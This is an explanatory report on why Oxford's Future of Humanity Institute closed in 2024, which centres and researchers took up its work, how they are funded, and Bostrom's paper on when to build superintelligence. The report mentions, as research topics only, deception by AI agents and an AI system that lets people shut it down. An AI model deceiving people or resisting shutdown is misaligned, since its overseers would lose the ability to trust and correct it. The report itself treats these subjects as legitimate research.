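# Did existential-risk research lose credibility after the Future of Humanity Institute closed?

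## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and why did it close?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could destroy them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran for almost nineteen years until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Because FHI had pioneered the academic study of existential risk, its closure led people to ask whether the subject had fallen out of favour or whether Oxford had only ended its support for one institute.

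An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even though people survived it. Existential-risk research studies such threats from any source, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the researchers hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They reason that far more people could live in the future than are alive now. If an event cut that future off, the loss would be far greater than the lives it ended at the time, so even a small reduction in its probability might be worth a great deal. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, started with global poverty and later took up this reasoning. Its donors became a main source of money for the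 research. Existential-risk research, longtermism and effective altruism share many of the same people and funders, but someone can want fewer pandemics and safer AI without accepting longtermism or joining a movement.

### From three-year project to forty staff

James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, provided FHI's founding money through a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that gift paid for Bostrom and three researchers, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), a journalist's history based largely on interviews with former staff. One of the three was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who arrived in January 2006 and stayed until the institute closed. Most of the figures for FHI's growth come from Sandberg's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), so they are the institute's own.

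FHI had little money at first, and its researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. An EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement ran from 2006 to 2008. The reinsurer Amlin later paid £0.9 million for research on whether the catastrophe models that insurers share could set off a crisis. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's income came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created, about 20% from Amlin, and about 20% from private donors.

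FHI grew through its work on AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines that surpass human intelligence. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with similar concerns, and the European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million. Open Philanthropy, the effective-altruist foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's home within the university. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff working on AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity and what Bostrom called macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's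 long-term future.

FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent. Sandberg blames the Faculty, which had too little administrative capacity to process new hires and later stopped hiring altogether.

The new money also weakened FHI's ties to the academics around it. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." Once donors asked for few particular outputs, FHI had less need to publish such papers. It had also become bigger than the Faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

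### The last years

In late 2020, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost the ability to hire and to raise money. Its closing statement attributed both freezes to the Faculty. Staff negotiated occasional exceptions. Without new hires, FHI shrank faster than many organisations would have, because it gave its researchers contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Its largest team left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI's headcount was back at its 2017 level.

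In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had built FHI's two-year programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter, which he later showed to Ough, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and placed his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt had shared the letter with colleagues and some allies of the institute, and it then reached the Faculty, though not through him. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but estimated that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

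Two scandals followed. The first involved Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who was planning a great deal of longtermist philanthropy from the Bahamas. FHI staff were among those who travelled back and forth in the summer of 2022. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in fraud late that year, which damaged the reputations of effective altruism and FHI.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996 to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds). The Daily Beast reported that somebody had been searching the group's archive and Bostrom wanted to disclose the email first. In the email Bostrom, then 23, gave the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of a blunt style he enjoyed. He said he believed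 the claim, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. In the apology he repudiated all of this but left open whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, a question he called outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology.

Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. It suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When his colleagues asked the university about FHI's status, it refused to speak to them, saying this was a matter for the director. The investigation ended in his favour on 10 August 2023. The university wrote in a letter that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom (2023) quotes the letter, with an omission, below the apology on his website.

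Bostrom returned to an institute with little left to direct. Senior staff had looked for solutions, including hiring a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom led the research, moving to one of Oxford's colleges, and transferring to the Faculty of Physics. They also discussed leaving the university, but staff valued the connection with Oxford. None of these plans worked out, and in late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted him to return his computer.

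### Obstruction, neglect or scandal

Oxford has said little in public about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times in April 2024 that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI as a result. In another version of the statement, quoted in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* (2024), the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Both versions credited FHI with an important contribution, and neither gave a reason for closing it. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and that when he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, the university said it had not. Oxford has neither confirmed nor contradicted this account, and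 it answered Ough's detailed questions with only the public statement.

Bostrom and Sandberg blame the Faculty. Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy" and Sandberg of gradual suffocation, and former staff give specific examples. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a COVID-19 forecasting project and was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide. The university would have found the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. The freeze caused most of the damage, whatever the motive for it.

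The evidence on motive is thin. Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty and university meant to stifle FHI's work, and several said that relations worsened under a new faculty chair from 2018. The chair declined to comment. An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. But hostility to the subject can hardly be the whole explanation, because until 2025 the same Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group that studied which problems most deserve resources.

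Other insiders put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." The offences were petty, such as staff using Gmail instead of Outlook, travelling without risk assessments, and once leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card. FHI made a bigger misjudgement when it asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say was badly received.

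In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a longer version of his history, Ough (2025) suggests that philosophy contributed to the impatience. In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom had argued that delay in settling space squanders potential lives, citing an estimate of at least 10^46 lives per century for our galactic supercluster. People who take such numbers seriously may find it hard to wait for a committee. The same chapter reports that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's existence, and many of them suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. They saw the danger a year ahead, but the institute still did not mend the relationship.

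Sandberg's evidence on this point deserves particular weight because he was criticizing his own institute. In the "Where we failed" section of the final report, he wrote that FHI had not invested enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the Faculty, had several times badly misjudged how its messages would sound elsewhere in Oxford, and had only partly managed to replace its informal structure as it grew. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. The complaints about the Faculty and those about Bostrom's management describe two sides of the same quarrel. The Faculty used its power to stop FHI from hiring, but FHI had given it reasons to do so for years and seems to have had few friends there who would argue on its behalf.

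Another possible explanation is damage to FHI's reputation. Cherwell discussed the closure alongside both the 1996 email and Bankman-Fried's fraud, and an FHI alumnus told Ough that the email and the argument over the apology had further hurt the institute's name. These scandals can't explain how the trouble began, because the freeze came about two years before FTX collapsed and the email resurfaced, and by then FHI had already lost much of its staff. They could have contributed to the closure, though. The Faculty decided to let the contracts lapse within a year of the email's exposure, when it could instead have lifted the freeze, and the scandals can't have helped anyone arguing for that. However, no document or witness shows that they affected the decision, and the only report of what the university said about the email is Bostrom's, which is a denial.

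Nearly all of the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. Sandberg warned that his report would be neither unbiased nor complete, and nobody from the Faculty explains the freeze in either of Ough's histories. On the available evidence, the most likely explanation is that a long administrative dispute closed FHI and that the scandals, at most, made a rescue less likely. Faculty minutes might change that account considerably. Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, called the institute's death "overdetermined" in his eulogy at a pub gathering for the staff. Nobody on either side has said that FHI closed because of the quality of its research, although the philosophers' reported low opinion of FHI may have made it easier to close.

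The closure is therefore weak evidence about the standing of existential-risk research, and people who ask whether the field lost credibility may mean different things. Some want to know whether its institutions survived, which depends on contracts, budgets and host universities. Others want to know whether its ideas kept their influence on governments, AI companies and funders, which can go on using a concept long after the group that developed it has gone. Credibility in the strict sense is how seriously a given audience, such as academics, governments or the public, takes the research, and it can vary a great deal between audiences. If the don's impression was right, Oxford's philosophers thought little of FHI in the same years that the United Nations and the British Parliament were inviting its staff to speak.

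## Which university centres carried on the work?

When Oxford closed FHI, a university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work. The Global Priorities Institute, the obvious candidate, closed fifteen months later. Cambridge already had a centre for existential risk, founded before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published.

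### Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. They wanted to apply some of Cambridge's brainpower and scientific prestige to humanity's long-term survival, according to its *About us* page. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, when FHI was ten years old, so CSER grew up alongside FHI rather than as its replacement. The two had people in common, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, who also served as CSER's executive director.

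Most researchers in this area study one danger, such as nuclear war or climate change, and only a handful of centres study several together, Feder reports in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, told Feder why it helps to study them together. A volcanic eruption, a climate disaster and a nuclear winter could each leave people short of food, so a government that makes its food supply more resilient against one is better prepared for the others. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many people might live in the distant future, so someone who has never heard of longtermism can accept it.

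Nobody can study human extinction from past cases, so CSER's researchers often rely on structured expert elicitation. They question specialists about risks with too little data to forecast, using a procedure meant to control for the specialists' biases. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a web page about the centre's influence, credits this method with an early report on the malicious use of AI. It also credits CSER with creating a parliamentary group on future generations and inspiring a campaign for a bill on the same subject. The university wrote the page to advertise its own research, so an outsider might divide the credit differently.

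Some of the policy work is practical. One CSER researcher developed a bond index that lets big investors see where their money goes and avoid fossil fuels or AI if they wish. Others have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. CSER staff have also joined role-playing exercises with military leaders, and Amadae told Feder that it was surprisingly easy to persuade the officers to buy more types of weapons.

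This breadth makes it harder to say what distinguishes existential-risk research from ordinary disaster research. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a sample of research funding in the humanities and social sciences, includes two CSER projects, one on outbreaks of infectious disease where societies and ecosystems have been disrupted and the other on the cascading effects of lethal humidity. Both are serious subjects, but an epidemiologist or a climate scientist could study disasters of that size without using the phrase "existential risk".

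### A degree, a small staff and uncertain money

CSER admitted its first master's students in October 2025. Cambridge advertised the one-year degree in global risk and resilience as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. About 30 students from 14 countries took it, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026 and, according to Feder, are going into fields including finance, the civil service and think tanks. Some are interested in the PhD programme that CSER plans to open in autumn 2027. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes a free textbook on nuclear weapons that CSER published in May 2026 with the University of Helsinki, which runs an open course based on it.

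The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a good deal smaller than FHI was at its peak. In January 2025 it listed 18 full-time staff, nine of them research associates. It has since appointed assistant professors to teach the new degree. One of them, Alexandru Marcoci, works on AI risk and was earlier a policy fellow in the British government's science and technology department, according to his profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

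CSER may benefit from being small. FHI outgrew the Faculty that was supposed to administer it, but CSER belongs to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in 2023 for centres of this kind. The Institute also houses two centres that work mainly on AI, and its *People* page listed 53 names in May 2026. The School of Arts and Humanities, one level up, has about 700 staff, so CSER is unlikely to become too large for its hosts to administer.

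The money has been less secure. A grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts from philanthropists, supported CSER from 2019 to 2024. Other donors included the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes took the grant as a sign that CSER had turned from a "start-up" into "an established part of the landscape". That was premature, because in 2023 the centre still needed $1 million from the Future of Life Institute to recruit a director. The gift paid for a full five-year position, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up that July, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

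Fifteen months later Cambridge was advertising for a new director. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered one year in the first instance and gave no reason for the vacancy. The new director would have to raise funds and lead efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", which suggests that the Centre's place there was less secure than an established department's. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025 and was still director in the summer of 2026.

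Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and friend of Rees, endowed a professorship of global risk at CSER with a multi-million-dollar gift. Investment income from the endowment pays for the post, so it does not disappear when a grant runs out. Rees, who had co-founded CSER more than a decade earlier, called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", according to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*.

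### Oxford's more conventional institute

In Oxford, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had tried a more traditional academic approach. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the entry *Global Priorities Institute* on the EA Forum, an effective-altruist discussion site. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was its founding director. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over in 2023. Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's biggest donor in its later years, later gave GPI £2.065 million for running costs and then another £2.395 million.

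After FHI closed, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, called GPI the closest thing to it left at Oxford and thought many GPI papers could just as well have come from FHI. GPI's staff worked in philosophy, economics and psychology, on questions such as whether the far future should dominate our moral decisions and how to design an AI system that will let people shut it down. Their papers differed from FHI's mostly in being written for journals that other academics in those disciplines already read.

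The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*, a closing statement with a long list of publications, shows how well this worked. In philosophy, GPI's own staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, all among the most selective journals in the discipline. The economics list looks just as strong, with articles in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, but GPI's research affiliates wrote those, not its staff. These articles are better evidence that established economists were willing to be publicly associated with GPI than of the institute's own output.

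GPI also ran a pre-doctoral programme in economics, which employed graduates as researchers before they started a PhD. Its alumni received 14 placements, according to the closing statement, at universities including MIT, Stanford, Chicago, Columbia and the London School of Economics. These departments choose from a great many applicants, and they evidently did not count two years of global priorities research against them.

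### Criticism from inside

GPI published some of the sharpest academic criticism of existential-risk research, much of it by David Thorstad, a philosopher on its staff. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023) challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, an idea Bostrom's argument about delay in settling space had relied on. Thorstad argues that pessimism about risk can weaken the case for reducing it. If every coming century is as dangerous as this one, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives the present danger, so survival now adds much less future than the astronomical estimates imply. A defender has to argue separately that the danger will fall sharply after some "time of perils".

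Thorstad followed this with *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* in *Ethics* in 2024. Two other papers deal with AI. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes the idea that AI systems could improve themselves so fast that they soon far surpass human intelligence. *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* questions how much follows from mathematical results cited as evidence that AI agents will tend to seek power.

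Other contributors to GPI's publications had doubts too. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Their paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), which Thorstad and Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett. The book also contains Greaves and William MacAskill's case for a strong form of longtermism.

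GPI shared the criticism with the effective altruists who helped fund the institute. Its EA Forum account posted summaries of Thorstad's papers, and Thorstad's own 2022 post there on the "time of perils" drew 67 comments. The critics may be wrong, but an institute with longtermist funding employed a philosopher who attacked longtermist arguments. Leading journals also published several articles refuting those arguments, which they rarely do for ideas that their referees consider silly.

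### Would convention have saved FHI?

GPI published in the right journals, kept to recognised disciplines and sent its junior researchers to good departments. It closed later than FHI, at the end of July 2025, but had lasted only seven years to FHI's nineteen. Comparing the two Oxford institutes therefore gives little reason to think that FHI could have survived by behaving more like GPI.

GPI's closing statement gives no reason for the closure and does not identify who decided on it. The EA Forum page shows no sign of a long public winding-down, and GPI was announcing new research agendas there as late as November 2024. The comparison therefore shows only that a conventional academic record is not enough to keep an institute open. It does not show whether such a record would have spared FHI its quarrel with the Faculty. GPI's closure is also poor evidence that Oxford had turned against the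 subject, because a donor, a university or an institute's own leaders can end a project for reasons unrelated to its research.

Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who worked at Oxford's GPI on how people think about human extinction and potentially conscious AI systems, is now an assistant professor at one of CSER's sister centres in Cambridge. Some Oxford philosophers went to Forethought, a research nonprofit outside the universities.

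### Chicago and the students

The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, started with teaching. The physicist Daniel Holz founded it a few years after CSER opened. It offers an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and a ten-week summer research fellowship, which more than 100 students from around the world have taken since 2022. Fellows have studied topics including the climate effects of nuclear winter, wastewater monitoring for signs of a pandemic, and deception by AI agents.

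Holz, like Amadae, thinks the dangers have to be studied together. Holz told Feder that worries about AI are generally about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyberattacks. That is a narrower worry than the one that made FHI famous, that a superintelligent machine is dangerous by itself. However, a student who co-founded XLab's AI safety group named that danger to Feder. The lab has no degree of its own yet, but Holz hopes eventually to offer one and to create a new discipline. One of the lab's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for Connelly's post at CSER.

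### Degrees, referees and short contracts

Donors can pay researchers anywhere, but only universities can award their students degrees. The University of Cambridge wrote in its 2025 *Teaching Associate* advertisement for the new course that the degree would "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners". Graduates can take that credential to a ministry or a bank where nobody has heard of CSER. Peer review similarly gives ideas credibility. Some researchers outside universities submit to journals, but academic careers depend on peer-reviewed papers, and a nonprofit's donors may not care about them.

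Of all the benefits they offer, universities have been slowest to provide permanent posts. Cambridge advertised the two assistant professorships that lead CSER's degree as fixed-term jobs. A third, advertised in early 2026, had funds for three years in the first instance (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). These terms are hardly better than FHI's were. If Cambridge imposed a hiring freeze like Oxford's, CSER could lose most of its teachers within three years, while Feinberg's professor would remain.

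Teaching also takes up time that FHI's researchers mostly had free for their own work. In 2025 Cambridge sought a teaching associate, on a salary starting at £34,866, who would spend 80% of the job on teaching and 20% on administration, and fit in research outside term. A university also controls hiring and decides whether a centre may accept a grant, even when someone else is paying, as FHI discovered.

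## Where did FHI's staff and questions go outside the universities?

### Bostrom's new organisation

Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a British limited company. Its Companies House register entry, *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED*, lists one officer, Tobias Newberry, who became director on 7 August 2023, and gives his occupation as chief of staff. Newberry had spent a few years at FHI and GPI, according to an EA Forum comment that begins *Nick Bostrom’s website now lists him as “Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative*. When Newberry became director, Bostrom was still suspended and the Faculty of Philosophy had not yet decided to let FHI's contracts lapse, so somebody was evidently preparing for work outside Oxford before FHI closed.

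Bostrom is not an officer of the company. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he dates his post there from 2024 and calls himself its founder and principal researcher. A press page about him, *Media resources and contact information*, gives his title as Director of Research.

The traceable grants are small and come from CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's evaluators recommended $154,000 for the initiative in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $60,000 in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund also makes some grants before its evaluators finish, and recipients keep the excess if the final recommendation is lower. The initiative's early grants were $170,000 and $80,000, both above the final recommendations, so it probably received about $250,000 in total. That might cover one or two salaries,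 while FHI's 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy was £13.3 million.

Other donors may also support the initiative. Bostrom chairs a second organisation outside Oxford, the Future of Humanity Foundation, a charity registered in November 2020, around the time the hiring freeze began. It exists partly to support FHI but can fund other projects. It took in £270,351 and spent £72,821 in the year to March 2022, the last year for which OpenCharities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* gives figures.

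Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, about life after superintelligent AI has gone well, came out three weeks before FHI closed. Since then he has worked on digital minds, which FHI had started a programme on near its end, and has written a paper about them with Carl Shulman. Ough thought *Deep Utopia* might be Bostrom's last book, because books take years and, with advanced AI approaching, Bostrom preferred shorter projects. But the press page mentions another book in progress, on an undisclosed topic.

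The initiative therefore appears to support one researcher and a small team. It continues work on Bostrom's questions, but a company with one director and grants of this size can't support forty staff and a stream of visitors as FHI did.

### When to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should ban advanced AI. Bostrom points out that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill the patient more slowly.

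Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

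The general version allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m can expect to live another 1/m years, so an immediate launch is better than none if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The acceptable risk is as high as 97% largely because the assumed lifespan is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, with no gain in quality of life, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33%.

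In the model, some people die while waiting for researchers to make the technology safer. At a yearly death risk of one in forty, about 22% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. Measured by expected years of life, launching now with a 20% chance of killing everyone is slightly better than waiting ten years for a perfectly safe launch. Launching now gives each person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years, while waiting gives about 1,099, including the years lived during the delay.

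In Bostrom's fuller models, discounting future years by 3% annually favours a later launch, and so does assuming that people value their thousandth extra year less than their first. A better quality of life after launch favours an earlier one. The best delay is under ten years over most of the range he considers.

Bostrom also separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects only moderate progress on safety in the first period, because researchers can't yet study the AGI itself. Once they can, he assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

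The model includes only people who already exist. If future generations are included too, a ten-year delay does very little harm compared with the immense expected loss from a 20% chance of extinction. Bostrom acknowledges this, citing his 2003 paper on astronomical waste to show that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. He had meant to analyse the timing from that perspective too, but he wrote in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had left this for future work "which might never get done". He also left out what he calls arcane considerations, including the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

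Bostrom, the philosopher who made existential risk an academic subject, has written a long paper about AI risk that omits the main reason he gave for caring about extinction. Omitting it is a legitimate way to isolate one consideration, but readers have taken the paper as advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires some things about Bostrom, read it as a case for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Both readings fit the paper's calculations better than its caveats.

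### The teams outside the universities

The largest group to leave FHI left in 2021, three years before the closure, when its Governance of AI Program became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had come to FHI in 2017 to start the programme. According to Sandberg, the reasoning was that a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use it.

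Sandberg writes that the team wanted to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Dafoe himself took a job at DeepMind, Google's AI company.

Forethought took up some of FHI's broader questions. Its researchers include William MacAskill, the philosopher who defended strong longtermism with Greaves, and Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar. They study how society should prepare for superintelligent AI, including what to do if it arrives quickly. FHI called similar work macrostrategy, but its version also covered subjects with little connection to AI.

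Sandberg took one of those subjects to the then-new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. At FHI he had started a programme called Grand Futures, which tried to work out the physical limits on what any civilisation could achieve and how far humanity is from them. Ough wrote in November 2024 that Sandberg was close to publishing a reputedly gigantic book on the subject.

The former colleagues still read one another's work. In his timing paper, Bostrom thanks Sandberg, Moorhouse and Ord for comments, as well as Owen Cotton-Barratt, despite Cotton-Barratt's critical resignation letter.

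### Who left because of the closure?

FHI's contracts were short, so people were always leaving. Anyone who left before the freeze began in late 2020 would probably have gone anyway.

| Name | Role at FHI | Destination | Date | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | AI safety researcher | DeepMind, later OpenAI and then Anthropic | Left FHI by 2017 | Before the freeze | Ough, for OpenAI and Anthropic |
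| Allan Dafoe | Head of the AI governance team | DeepMind | 2021 | During the freeze | Sandberg, for the FHI role |
| Tobias Newberry | Staff member at FHI and GPI | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | August 2023 | During the freeze | Companies House |
| Nick Bostrom | Director | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | 2024 | Closure | Bostrom |
| Anders Sandberg | Senior researcher | Mimir Center | 2024 | Closure | Ough |
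| Toby Ord | Senior researcher | Oxford Martin School, on AI governance | By November 2024 | Closure | Ough |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher | Co-founder of a start-up for safe AI | By November 2024 | Uncertain | Ough |
| Eric Drexler | Senior researcher | Continued work on AI governance and strategy | By November 2024 | Uncertain | Ough |

Leike had left FHI for DeepMind by 2017, when he co-authored an early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. FHI's troubles therefore did not lead to his career in the AI companies.

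It is harder to say why people left between late 2020 and late 2023. The hiring freeze stopped FHI from replacing people, and Sandberg blames it for the loss of lead researchers and most of the junior ones. But a freeze doesn't force anyone out, and Dafoe had a good outside offer. Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration, left in June 2022 after working up to 22 hours a day. Her departure is easier to connect with the institute's decline.

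The closure itself moved only a few well-known researchers, and Ord went no further than the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder.

### Access and independence

A safety researcher at an AI company can study models that outsiders never see. Bostrom's timing paper gives a reason to value that access. If progress on safety is fastest just after AGI exists, researchers without access to the system will miss the most productive months. Researchers inside the company will also be closer to the people who decide whether to deploy the system.

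FHI achieved some of this from Oxford. Owain Evans, who worked on AI alignment there, created a test of AI truthfulness with two of the institute's research scholars, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. Several junior researchers took temporary posts in government. Jade Leung, an early member of the governance team, worked with Ord and others on a 2021 report about Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and a minister mentioned it favourably in a speech. But neither a government secondment nor a public benchmark can give researchers access to unreleased models, where access is most useful.

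Researchers who move to AI companies lose independence. A company that sells AI has a financial interest in finding that its models are safe, and it controls which results its staff may publish. It can also ignore their results and release a model despite a serious problem they found. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect deployment.

A researcher as sought-after as Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, can change employers more easily than a junior researcher can. But this offers only limited protection, because the two companies are competing to build the same kind of system.

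A stronger reply is that researchers outside the companies aren't fully independent either. FHI needed Oxford's permission to hire, and the nonprofits need donors, often the same one. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of Tallinn's money to GovAI ($756,000), Forethought ($103,000) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative ($311,000), as well as to Bostrom's company. According to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *July 2021*, Tallinn had also given $675,000 to the effective-altruist Long-Term Future Fund. He is a trustee of the foundation that Bostrom chairs, as is Malo Bourgon, one of the twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Another evaluator was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator.

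There is no sign that these connections won anyone special treatment, and Bostrom's company received one of the smaller awards. But the researchers have spread out much more than their sources of funding have, so several successors would have funding problems at the same time if Tallinn lost interest.

In 2025 the fund began offering some money as matching pledges, which organisations can claim only by raising money from other donors. One stated aim was to make the organisations more independent. GovAI was to receive $696,000 of its $756,000 in this form. Matching pledges can bring in new donors, but the fund still chooses which organisations can offer them a match. An AI company's safety team has a single funder, which owns the models the team is supposed to criticise. Because the company sells those models, it has a stronger incentive than a philanthropist to avoid learning about their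 problems.

### Work that no employer needs

FHI's researchers also worked on questions that no company or ministry would have paid them to answer. Some, such as what music would be like in a world with more than one dimension of time, never became useful. Others did, including those in a book chapter that grew into *Superintelligence*.

Sandberg describes this as FHI's method. It looked for a neglected subject, showed that researchers could make progress on it, attracted people to it and then left it to others. By this account, GovAI's departure and the careers of people who now work on AI safety elsewhere were partly successes. Subjects that had once drawn what Sandberg calls "sneers of derision" no longer needed FHI's protection, so the closure is a loss mainly for subjects that still need it.

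Oxford had never supplied much of that protection. FHI's researchers gained their freedom only when donors began giving large sums with few conditions. A donor could pay for the same freedom in Stockholm or London, and Bostrom and Sandberg still have it. Ord said in his eulogy for FHI that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation it had been, and that perhaps this was okay.

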